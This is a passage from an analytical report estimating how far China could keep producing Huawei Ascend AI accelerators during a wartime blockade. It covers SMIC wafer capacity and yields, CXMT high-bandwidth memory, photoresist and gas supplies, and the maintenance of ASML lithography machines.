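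SMIC does not publish its capacity for advanced chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives what it calls conservative estimates of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. If capacity started at 45,000 wafers a month, doubling it would add three times the increase SemiAnalysis expected that year.

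SMIC's accounts fit the lower forecast better. In the second quarter of 2026 it added 8,000 wafers of monthly capacity across all its processes. At that rate, it would add 32,000 in a year. SemiAnalysis's forecast would require about half of that increase, while doubling would require more than all of it. However, this is limited evidence from a single quarter, and SMIC could also convert older production lines. The two forecasts may also start from different baselines, since SemiAnalysis counts everything at 7 nanometres and below.

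SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI uses a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres to show how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of those chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same density of defects. By the same formula, about 35% of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work. A wafer has room for roughly 140 of these dies, so it would produce about 50 good ones. That is enough for 25 accelerators with two dies each, or 20 if a fifth failed in packaging.

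Making the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would take about 4,500 wafers a month, at 20 accelerators a wafer. That is less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity, and even at half the yield, the share would be about 15%.

Wafer supply should therefore not be limiting Huawei yet. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill. The two views are compatible, because SMIC also makes phone processors on its advanced lines. Phone processors are smaller than Ascend dies, so a larger share of them work, and Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that they made better business sense. Huawei is also a national champion, so smaller chip designers are more likely to run short of capacity.

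Some of those designers are growing fast anyway. Cambricon, a Beijing company whose accelerators are popular with ByteDance, doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026 to about $890 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In a war, the government could give Huawei and Cambricon more wafers by ordering SMIC to make fewer phone processors.

Huawei is building its own factories too. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, and press reports in 2025 suggested that factories linked to it could together outproduce SMIC within a year. That had not happened by August 2026, when SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7-nanometre logic.

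### Memory from CXMT

Memory limits Huawei much more than logic does. CXMT, based in Hefei, is China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it has to produce DRAM dies that are larger and harder to make, run tiny vertical connections through them, and stack eight or twelve of them without cracking or warping.

Few of CXMT's wafers go into HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 5,000 of the company's 265,000 wafers a month were used for HBM at the end of 2025, and projects 30,000 out of 350,000 by the end of 2026. In the paper's model, 35% of the dies pass the first tests and 70% of those survive stacking and packaging, for an overall yield of about 25%.

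People familiar with CXMT's plans later gave Reuters similar figures. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, the company was about to begin limited production of HBM3E, a newer generation. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

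No Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. That casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM this year. Epoch AI calculated that figure from SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates and assumptions about yield and Huawei's share. It also assumed that a smaller company, XMC, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. XMC has been building a 3,000-wafer line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. Huawei must have some source of HBM, because it put its first Ascend 950DTs into service in August, but it does not name the manufacturer.

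CXMT has little commercial reason to make more HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer and a much higher profit margin. A wartime government could order it to make more HBM anyway, but CXMT would still need special equipment to convert its DRAM lines and somewhere to stack the dies. Its HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, which will cost at least $2.5 billion, is due for completion at the end of 2026.

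Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, are also testing CXMT's HBM3E for products that could appear in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. This decline matters more to Huawei than to China, because HBM sold to Cambricon still goes into Chinese accelerators.

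### Packaging and clusters

A packaging company mounts the logic dies and memory on an interposer. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have long experience of this work. Packaging large accelerators is still risky, because one bad joint can waste two good logic dies and several stacks of scarce HBM. In its estimate for earlier Ascends, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

Huawei then joins the finished chips into what it calls supernodes, groups of racks with very fast links between chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips, each more powerful, in one rack. *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes built from the 910C. If each has 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 in total.

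The supernode planned for the Ascend 950 is much larger, with up to 8,192 chips. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a group of 1,024 chips, and joins eight of these groups. Neighbouring chips have the best connections, while data for a distant group must travel over shared links that can become congested. Programmers therefore have to keep the heaviest communication between nearby chips. One of the first 950DT clusters, in Shanghai, holds at most 1,024 chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. In early December Huawei was still testing its 950DT supernodes for training.

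The network equipment could also become a bottleneck in wartime. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have its network switch chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and is stockpiling them. If that supply ended, SMIC would have to make the chips on lines that could otherwise produce accelerators.

### Foreign parts in the 2026 chips

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from how many chips each source of memory could support. Its total implies that a 950 is equivalent to about half an H100 and a 910C to about 0.8 of one, and the H100e figures for individual chips below are based on these ratios.

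| Chip | Units | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Slower memory, available from Chinese makers |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |
| Total | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

Chinese firms bought most of the stockpiled HBM just before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of China's 13 million foreign stacks, including 7 million in the month between when the controls were announced and when they were enforced.

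Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million HBM stacks, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million gigabytes, including packaging losses. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for another 280,000 Ascend 910Cs, and HBM smuggled in 2025 would be enough for a further 150,000.

The smuggling estimate is weak. Epoch AI treated unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products, above the normal level, as revenue from smuggled HBM and divided that excess by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

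Huawei also had a stock of foreign logic dies, having obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC in breach of American export controls. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out within nine months. SMIC could replace the dies, but no Chinese company could replace the HBM in the same quantity.

Patel and colleagues also predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, at 240,000, but the two aren't independent because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers. Epoch AI's total is much higher mainly because it includes the 950PR. That chip appears to use something like the low-power memory found in phones, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models.

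Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory, so the chip can use slower memory. Tom's Hardware's survey of the memory industry describes the 950PR's memory as HBM, while Epoch AI infers a cheaper type from the chip's low memory speed and a purported photograph. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could supply the cheaper type, so the 950PR would probably stay in production after the foreign HBM ran out.

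The earlier estimate of 2.5 million H100e already in China was based on Huawei adding 270,000 to 620,000 in 2026. If Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 is right and every chip reaches a customer by the end of the year, China would have about 2.9 million.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce around 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. The estimate uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It also assumes that yields improve and that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator.

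Allowing for the five-month delay, the same wafer forecast suggests that about three and a half times as many HBM wafers would go into 2027's chips as into 2026's. Huawei would get a slightly smaller share of them. It would then produce roughly 400,000 H100e with Chinese HBM in 2027. If it also kept making the 950PR or a similar chip at the 2026 rate, the total would be about 800,000 H100e in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028.

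Epoch AI calculates 12 to 18 million H100e for 2030. It optimistically assumes that Chinese companies will be starting 2 million DRAM wafers a month by then, nearly six times CXMT's expected capacity at the end of 2026, and will use 30% of them for HBM. Some other forecasts put the country's capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month. Epoch AI also had to guess the speed and memory of the Ascend 980, which Huawei has not yet described in detail. It treats the result as a scenario for a very successful expansion.

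All these forecasts assume that SMIC, CXMT and the packaging companies can keep importing materials, machines and spare parts, and that foreign engineers will keep servicing the machines. They don't estimate how much the factories could make under a blockade.

### What Huawei's next chips require

Huawei plans to double the computing power of each generation roughly once a year.

| Chip | Planned date | Memory speed, terabytes a second | Main requirement |
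|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 9.6 | Larger or more numerous logic dies, and 288 gigabytes of HBM |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 14.4 | Bigger packages, and a SMIC process about 20% denser |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | Not published | Another doubling without stacked logic |
| Ascend 990 | 2030 | Not published | Two layers of logic bonded together |

According to Epoch AI, SMIC will make the 960's dies on the same process as the 950's, and the denser process expected for the 970 accounts for only a small part of that chip's planned fourfold gain over the 950. Most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which means more dies fail and each failed package costs more.

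Huawei is also designing its own HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) describes a design, due to appear at an engineering conference in 2027, in which Huawei bonds a control chip to a stack of five wafers. Its interface would be twice as wide as standard HBM4's, so it could move more data at once. But bonding whole wafers prevents engineers from discarding bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each of five wafers worked, only 59% of the stacks would contain five working dies, before accounting for repairs or bonding failures.

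The 960 has twice the 950DT's rated speed but three times the memory of the 96-gigabyte version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026. A given quantity of HBM would therefore provide a third less computing power in 960s than in 950DTs. In a wartime HBM shortage, Huawei might do better to delay the 960, unless its customers particularly needed more memory per chip.

The last step on the roadmap, stacked logic, is the hardest. Huawei calls the technique LogicFolding and is trying it first on phone chips, where it reports a 54% gain in transistor density. Both layers of a stack have to work, and Epoch AI calculates that at the defect density in its phone-chip example, only about 1% of two-layer stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Smaller dies would raise that share, but heat would still be a problem because an accelerator produces far more of it than a phone chip.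 The technique also depends on machines that bond whole wafers, and Epoch AI lists only one leading maker, the Austrian company EV Group. A war would probably cut off new machines from EV Group years before the first stacked Ascend was due.

### How far better clusters and memory could help

Optimists argue that comparisons of rated speed make Huawei's chips look worse than they are. With DeepSeek's improved inference software, one Huawei 950DT now generates text at about 30% of the rate of Nvidia's GB200, despite having only 17% of its arithmetic speed, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. The latest software changes alone made text generation 2.75 times as fast. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, where the 950DT is relatively strong. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2028 is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s when measured by memory speed, compared with around one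 million when measured by arithmetic speed.

This could matter a great deal for post-training. A laboratory could generate the model's practice attempts on Ascends and save its Nvidia chips for updating the model. The DeepSeek results are less encouraging for pre-training, which depends more on arithmetic. In prefill, which is also heavy on arithmetic, the 950DT handles about 26,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second, compared with nearly 78,000 for Nvidia's Blackwell.

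DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. It plans to pre-train its next major model, V5, on Ascend 950s, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), though the company hasn't confirmed this. Its earlier attempt to train on Ascends failed even with help from Huawei's engineers.

Huawei also claims that larger clusters can compensate for slower chips. Its executives say as many as 100,000 Ascends will soon be able to work in one cluster, The Straits Times reports. According to Li's *Huawei Connect 2026* (2026), the company says the 960 supernode will support models with up to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). But a bigger cluster only helps if there are enough chips to fill it, and Huawei has cut the planned size of the 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096. *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese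 news outlet SETN, cites experts who attribute the cut to shortages of production capacity and HBM. Huawei may also have wanted a supernode that was easier to build and program.

Huawei's delivery times and prices are clearer evidence of a shortage. Some companies that ordered 950DTs in the autumn of 2026 will not receive them until the second half of 2027. Huawei has raised the chip's price by 60%, and one of its chairmen, Xu Zhijun, admits the company cannot meet demand even within China. The sceptics are therefore probably right about the number of chips over the next two years, even if the optimists are right that each chip can do more useful work than its rated speed suggests.

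### A war that starts in 2027 or later

At the start of 2025, Huawei had enough foreign HBM in storage to keep making accelerators for more than a year. By 2027 it will probably have used that stock, so under a blockade it would depend on the HBM that CXMT produced each month. Smugglers could still bring in some HBM, because the stacks are small enough to carry across a land border. But in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, smuggled HBM supports 80,000 accelerators, which amount to only 40,000 H100e.

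Output would continue at first, because wafers already in the factories take months to become accelerators. With a five-month production time, nearly every chip finished in the first 90 days would come from a wafer started before the war. If the war began in 2027 and the factories could finish these wafers normally, they would add about 200,000 H100e in those 90 days.

After a year, output would depend on whether SMIC and CXMT could keep starting new wafers. At the peacetime rate, they would have added about 800,000 H100e, almost a third of the 2.5 million already in the country. At the higher failure rate estimated earlier, China would lose about 225,000 H100e in the first year, which the factories could replace by running at under a third of the peacetime rate.

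The war's starting date would make a large difference over three years. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use more than three times as many wafers for HBM at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. Each year of peace would also let Huawei install more chips and its suppliers improve their yields. A war that began in early 2027 would interrupt this expansion while CXMT was still learning to make HBM reliably.

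## Imported wafers, photoresists, chemicals and gases

Chip factories use up materials every day, so losing imports would affect production long before their machines wore out. Mainland China's market for chip materials was worth about $20.5 billion in 2024, 28% of the world total, according to industry figures quoted in leonliao's *Inside China’s Semiconductor Materials Catch-Up*. Chinese suppliers provide much of what is needed for older chips, but very little of some materials, above all photoresist, for the 7-nanometre process SMIC uses to make Huawei's accelerators.

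### What a chip factory uses up

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with photoresist, and shine light through a photomask, a quartz plate that carries the circuit pattern. A developing liquid washes away part of the resist, and gases or acids remove the film under the gaps. Other chemicals then clean the wafer, and a machine often polishes it flat with slurry, a liquid containing fine abrasive particles. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers in several exposures, each of which needs a fresh coat of resist. According to Semiconductor Digest, repeated exposures like these are the main reason demand is growing for the resists used in the most advanced DUV machines.

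All these materials must be extremely pure. One of the cheaper grades of process chemical contains about 100 parts per billion of each contaminating metal, according to *General Information* by the German supplier MicroChemicals, and advanced factories need far purer ones. The company warns that tracing a disappointing result to an impure chemical is almost impossible.

Engineers judge a new material by running it on the production line. They begin with test wafers, then put a few batches of real wafers through the whole factory alongside batches made with the old material, and compare how many chips work. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so each comparison takes at least that long. If the result is poor, the supplier changes the recipe and the engineers start again.

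Developing advanced photoresists and bringing them to mass production can take years. Dinglong, a materials company in Wuhan, began developing them in 2022 and had orders from two Chinese chipmakers by December 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s Photoresist* (2024). Its main plant started mass production in March 2026 (Tang, *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China’s First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant*, 2026).

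In a war, Beijing could tell factories to skip most of the testing and accept more defects. If an untested resist raised the number of defects on SMIC's wafers by half, the share of working Ascend 950 dies would fall from about 35% to 21%, by the yield formula used earlier. SMIC could make up the loss by processing more wafers. Huawei's 2026 output of Ascend 950s would need about 7,600 wafers a month instead of 4,500, still only an eighth of SMIC's advanced capacity. CXMT would find it harder to make up such a loss, because its HBM is already scarce.

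### Materials other than photoresist

Good figures for advanced chip production exist for only some materials. The shares below are rough, and those for polishing materials, helium and neon cover all uses or all kinds of chip.

| Material | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese share of supply, 2025–26 | Chinese makers | Typical storage life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan) | 10–15% | NSIG, TCL Zhonghuan | About a year, longer if cleaned again |
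| KrF photoresist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan), DuPont (US) | 1–5% | Red Avenue, Ruihong, Dinglong | 6–12 months |
| ArF and ArF immersion photoresist | As for KrF | Under 1% | Nata, Dinglong, Hengkun | 6–12 months |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu | None | Research only | Months |
| Photomask blanks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu, AGC (Japan) | Very low for advanced masks | Early-stage firms | Months once coated with resist |
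| Hydrofluoric acid and other wet chemicals | Stella Chemifa, Morita (Japan), BASF (Germany) | Substantial, but lower in the purest grades | Do-Fluoride, Jianghua | About a year |
| Polishing slurry and pads | DuPont, Entegris (US), Fujifilm | About 40% | Anji, Dinglong | 6–12 months for slurry |
| Packaging films | Ajinomoto (Japan) | Very low | Wazam | Months, kept cold |
| Helium | Qatar, Russia, US | Under 15% | A few gas plants | Liquid loses about 1% a day |
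| Neon | Ukraine until 2022 | Nearly all | Gas plants at steelworks | Years |

Wafers are easy to stockpile because the roughly 720,000 that SMIC's advanced lines use each year weigh only about 90 tonnes. Chinese wafer makers already sell to SMIC, and a tenth of the wafers its advanced lines use would be more than Huawei's accelerators need.

A factory uses very few photomask blanks, since one set of masks can print many thousands of wafers. An advanced chip might need 80 masks, weighing about 26 kilograms in all. Suppliers usually deliver blanks already coated with resist. Qian, Chan and colleagues (2002) warned in *Photomask blank shelf-life study on e-beam chemically amplified resists* that ageing of this coating would affect the finished mask's precision. A blockade on blanks would barely affect the Ascend 950, whose masks already exist. It would be a bigger problem for Huawei's next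 designs, each of which needs a new set.

China is well placed in acids because it mines much of the world's fluorspar, the mineral used to make hydrofluoric acid. Japanese firms have long bought Chinese acid and purified it further. The two leading Chinese makers of polishing materials had 39% of China's market in 2025, and Dinglong alone had a similar share of the market for polishing pads.

Packaging films are a weaker point. Ajinomoto makes nearly all the insulating film used in the circuit boards beneath large processors. Each package needs only a small piece, but the film spoils unless kept cold, and Chinese replacements are new.

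### Why photoresist is the hardest to replace

A photoresist has to match the light that prints the pattern. KrF resists work with krypton fluoride lasers at a wavelength of 248 nanometres, and ArF resists with argon fluoride lasers at 193 nanometres. Immersion lithography puts water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, so an ArF immersion resist must also withstand contact with water. SMIC's 7-nanometre process needs ArF immersion resist but not EUV resist, which only three Japanese companies mass-produce.

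The best figures for advanced factories come from China Securities (2025), a stock-market document by the bank that sponsored the listing of the materials maker Hengkun. It cites research by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan on factories that use 300 mm wafers. Chinese companies supplied about 10% of the i-line resist (an older type) used in these factories, 1% to 2% of the KrF resist and less than 1% of the ArF resist. Tom's Hardware's *China developing critical chipmaking supply chains* puts the KrF share at up to 5% and also puts the ArF share below 1%.

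Nata, one of the first Chinese companies to make ArF resist, earned just over 10 million yuan from it in 2024, according to China Daily. That was about 0.4% of the roughly 2.6 billion yuan Chinese factories spent on ArF resist that year. China aims to make 40% of its own photoresist by 2026, according to TrendForce, a target that includes older types. But the five largest Chinese makers had only about 9% of the whole Chinese photoresist market in the first nine months of 2025.

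Some Chinese suppliers also depend on imports. Hengkun earned two-thirds of its gross profit in 2024 by reselling foreign materials, and China Securities warns that the company still imports the main ingredients of its own products. Other firms are less exposed. Xuzhou B&C makes its own resins and light-sensitive compounds and has supplied the Japanese resist maker JSR since 2012, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026).

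Photoresist degrades in storage, which limits how long a prewar stockpile of Japanese resist would last. Its light-sensitive compounds slowly break down, and its resins can clump into particles that ruin a pattern. MicroChemicals lists shelf lives of six to nine months for several of Merck's resists, and guarantees only three months of remaining life on delivery. Kayaku Advanced Materials' *Shelf Life Policy* gives some of its own resists 13 months. These are older or specialised types, so the figures are only a guide to ArF immersion resist.

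Shelf life limits the size of a useful stockpile. If photoresist arrives with nine months of life left, a factory that always uses its oldest bottles first can hold at most nine months' supply, because anything more would expire before it was used. If SMIC cut production to Huawei's accelerators alone, a three-month supply for all its advanced lines would be enough for over three years, but most of it would expire within a year.

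Factories could make their photoresist last somewhat longer. MicroChemicals recommends keeping resist at 5–10°C if a customer wants to use it past its expiry date, and engineers could test each old batch before using it. SMIC could also save Japanese resist for the finest layers and use Chinese resist on the rest. China could stockpile the dry ingredients, which probably keep longer, and mix them when needed, but it would need the recipes, which resist makers guard closely.

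### How much resist SMIC needs

Take the forecast of 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026, and assume that each wafer goes through 80 exposures and that each coat takes 2 millilitres of resist, most of which spins off the edge. Resist weighs about as much as water, so the annual totals are:

- All of SMIC's advanced lines: 60,000 × 12 × 80 × 2 ml = about 115 tonnes.
- Huawei's Ascend 950s, at 4,500 wafers a month: about 9 tonnes.
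- CXMT's HBM, at 30,000 wafers a month and an assumed 50 exposures: about 36 tonnes.

A large cargo plane carries about 100 tonnes, so two flights a year could supply SMIC's advanced lines with photoresist. Three would be enough even if each coat took 5 millilitres. A plane could bring 30 tonnes every three months to keep the stock fresh. The resist needed to make a year's supply of Ascend 950s would fit in one lorry, so a sea blockade would hardly affect production of the chips through a lack of resist if somebody were willing to sell it.

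China's main difficulty would be finding a seller. Four Japanese companies hold over 70% of the world photoresist market, and Japan would probably side with the United States or at least enforce American sanctions. Photoresist would be harder to smuggle than accelerators. Few factories use immersion resist in volume, and suppliers often adjust it for each one, so an unknown customer ordering tonnes of it would attract attention.

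China could get around a Japanese ban by buying from South Korea. China Securities reports that the Korean manufacturer SKMP sells lithography materials directly to Hengkun's largest customer, a Chinese chipmaker, so engineers there have already approved some of its products. If Seoul stayed neutral and let the sales continue, aircraft or small ships could carry the materials across the Yellow Sea.

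China also has enough equipment to mix the resist itself. Nata can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year, and Dinglong's new plant can make 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist, more than twice what SMIC's advanced lines need. But chipmakers have barely begun to use this capacity. According to Hubei Dinglong's *Announcement on Voluntary Disclosure of Progress on Significant Orders* (2026), the plant delivered hundreds of gallons to two chipmakers in its first months, and they then ordered nearly 1,000 more. The new orders total less than four tonnes, or just over 1% of the plant's annual capacity. They are still encouraging, because both customers used the resist in mass production and reordered. The company does not say whether they used it at 7 nanometres.

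### What happened when supplies stopped

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and a plastic used in displays. Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August. Samsung and SK Hynix used their stocks while they tested hydrogen fluoride from Korean and Chinese suppliers, and within months they were using it in production. They did not replace Japanese photoresist as quickly. Samsung reportedly bought some from a Belgian plant part-owned by JSR, and Japan soon began to approve shipments. No large Korean factory reported stopping production. The case suggests that a rich chip industry can replace an imported acid within months, but it offers little evidence about the effects of losing advanced photoresist altogether, because South Korea could still import some.

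China experienced a small version of this in 2021. An earthquake off Fukushima in February damaged Shin-Etsu's KrF photoresist line, and the company stopped supplying some Chinese factories, according to the metals news service SMM. Chinese chipmakers faced a serious shortage, which helped domestic resist makers get trials for their products.

Neon was easier to replace. It makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV machines, and before 2022 two Ukrainian companies purified about half the world's supply for chipmaking. Both stopped production after Russia invaded, and prices rose many times over. Chipmakers kept their factories running by drawing on stocks, recycling gas and buying more from China, where steelworks capture neon as they separate oxygen from air. Under a blockade, China would have more neon than it needs.

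The loss of Qatari helium in 2026 was a larger test. Factories use helium to cool wafers and find leaks, and some of these uses have no good substitute. After attacks on the Ras Laffan gas complex, QatarEnergy halted production and on 2 March told customers it could not meet its contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. This removed about 30% of world supply. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told Scientific American that earlier oversupply would cover half the loss, leaving a shortage of around 15%.

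China was badly exposed to the helium shortage. It imported more than 95% of its helium in 2023 and still imports well over 85%, more than half of it from Qatar, according to Trivium China's *Beyond export controls*. Trivium also doubts that chip factories would get helium ahead of hospitals and the armed forces. Industry executives at a trade fair in Shanghai said the shortage had begun to affect some production by late March, according to *Helium Shipment Disruption Begins Impacting Chip Production*. The shortage cannot have hurt SMIC much, since the company had record sales in the second quarter.

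Stockpiled liquid helium leaks away at about 1% a day, according to IDTechEx. At that rate, 40% of an untouched stock would remain after 90 days and under 3% after a year. Compressed helium gas keeps better but takes up more space. China's best protection is therefore Russia, the only country quickly expanding production, according to *Helium and the Third Gulf War* (Roberts, 2026). Russia's main new plant is in the Amur region, which borders north-east China. Its full design capacity is close to the 63 million cubic metres that *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026) reports for Qatar in 2025. Lorries could bring the helium over the border in the same insulated containers that ships carry.

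### The dispute with Japan

China and Japan have been restricting trade with each other's companies in peacetime, and most of the pressure so far has come from China. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan's forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. China responded in January 2026 by banning exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, according to Semafor's *China-Japan feud escalates after Beijing unveils export curbs* (2026). In June it barred such exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put 20 more on a watch list, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026).

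In September Beijing began requiring importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to form silicon films, to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, according to La Nación's *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. The deposits make the gas more expensive for China's own chip factories, and Japan leads the world in the purest grade. Beijing presumably thinks Chinese producers can supply enough, or that its factories can bear the cost.

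Tokyo said it would respond appropriately. If Japan restricted photoresist exports in return, Chinese factories would suffer at once, but they would also learn, before a war, which Chinese resists worked. The threat alone is already speeding up the search for replacements, according to DIGITIMES's *China expedites photoresist localization to reduce Japan reliance*.

### How long the factories could keep going

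Stocks of nearly everything would probably last through the first 90 days of a blockade, provided Russia kept selling helium. SMIC and CXMT would use that time to quickly test Chinese materials.

The worst period would probably come between about nine months and two years into a blockade, when the last Japanese resist had expired and engineers were still learning to use its replacement. Material shortages alone might then hold Chinese accelerator output to about half its peacetime rate, with a plausible range of a quarter to three-quarters. Most of the loss would come from lower yields of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At half the peacetime rate, new chips would still outnumber those wearing out in data centres.

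Output could recover by the third year. Dinglong took about four years to go from starting research to mass production in peacetime, and a war could speed up that work. Unlike today, every factory in the country would also have to buy from Chinese makers, and engineers would accept a resist that was good enough.

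## Lithography machines without ASML

The Dutch company ASML made nearly all the lithography machines in China that can print 7-nanometre chips. A war would probably cut off China's access to ASML's engineers, spare parts and software. Chinese factories would then have to maintain their existing machines themselves while Chinese toolmakers tried to build new ones.

### How the machines print a circuit

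A lithography machine shines light through a photomask, and lenses shrink the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size on the wafer. A fast-moving stage carries the wafer under the lens as the machine prints one small rectangle at a time. The narrowest closely spaced lines it can print are about kλ/NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25.

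The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light. In air, NA reaches about 0.93, which gives lines 56 nanometres wide if k is 0.27. In immersion machines, water under the lens raises NA to 1.35 and narrows the lines to 39 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and print 13-nanometre lines, even with a lower NA and a higher k. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so these machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin.

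The finest lines in a chip labelled "7 nanometres" are closer to 20 nanometres wide. To print them with DUV, engineers split the pattern between several exposures. They might print every second line, then shift the mask slightly and print the lines in between. This technique, called multipatterning, can also make 5-nanometre chips with more exposures.

Each exposure has to line up with the previous ones. If the alignment error, called overlay, is too large, neighbouring lines touch or break. If a chip needed 30 extra exposures and each spoiled 1% of the dies, only 74% of the otherwise working dies would survive. The extra exposures also take up machine time. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips, according to Epoch AI.

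### How many machines AI chips need

ASML's China manager, Shen Bo, said the country had around 1,400 of the company's lithography and measuring machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports over 300, which may count only the more advanced machines. Most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

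SMIC and the memory maker CXMT do not publish how many of these machines they own, but the number needed to make AI chips can be estimated. If each machine averages 150 wafer exposures an hour around the clock, about half the top speed of a good ASML model, it would make 108,000 exposures a month.

| Production in 2026 | Wafers a month | Exposures per wafer | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend 950s | 4,500 | 80 | 3 or 4 |
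| CXMT's HBM | 30,000 | 50 | 14 |
| All of SMIC's advanced lines | 60,000 | 80 | 44 |

About 18 machines could therefore print all the logic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for Huawei's current Ascend chips, and older machines could print many of the less demanding layers. China could lose most of its lithography machines and still make AI chips at the 2026 rate if the state reserved the best remaining machines for that purpose.

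### How long they would run without ASML

The laser in an immersion machine can fire 6,000 pulses a second, and the discharges that produce them erode the electrodes in its gas chamber. A busy machine typically wears out a chamber within a year or two. Ultraviolet light also gradually damages optical parts, and pumps, seals and filters need replacing. Engineers must regularly recalibrate the machine, because small drifts in temperature or position ruin the alignment between chip layers.

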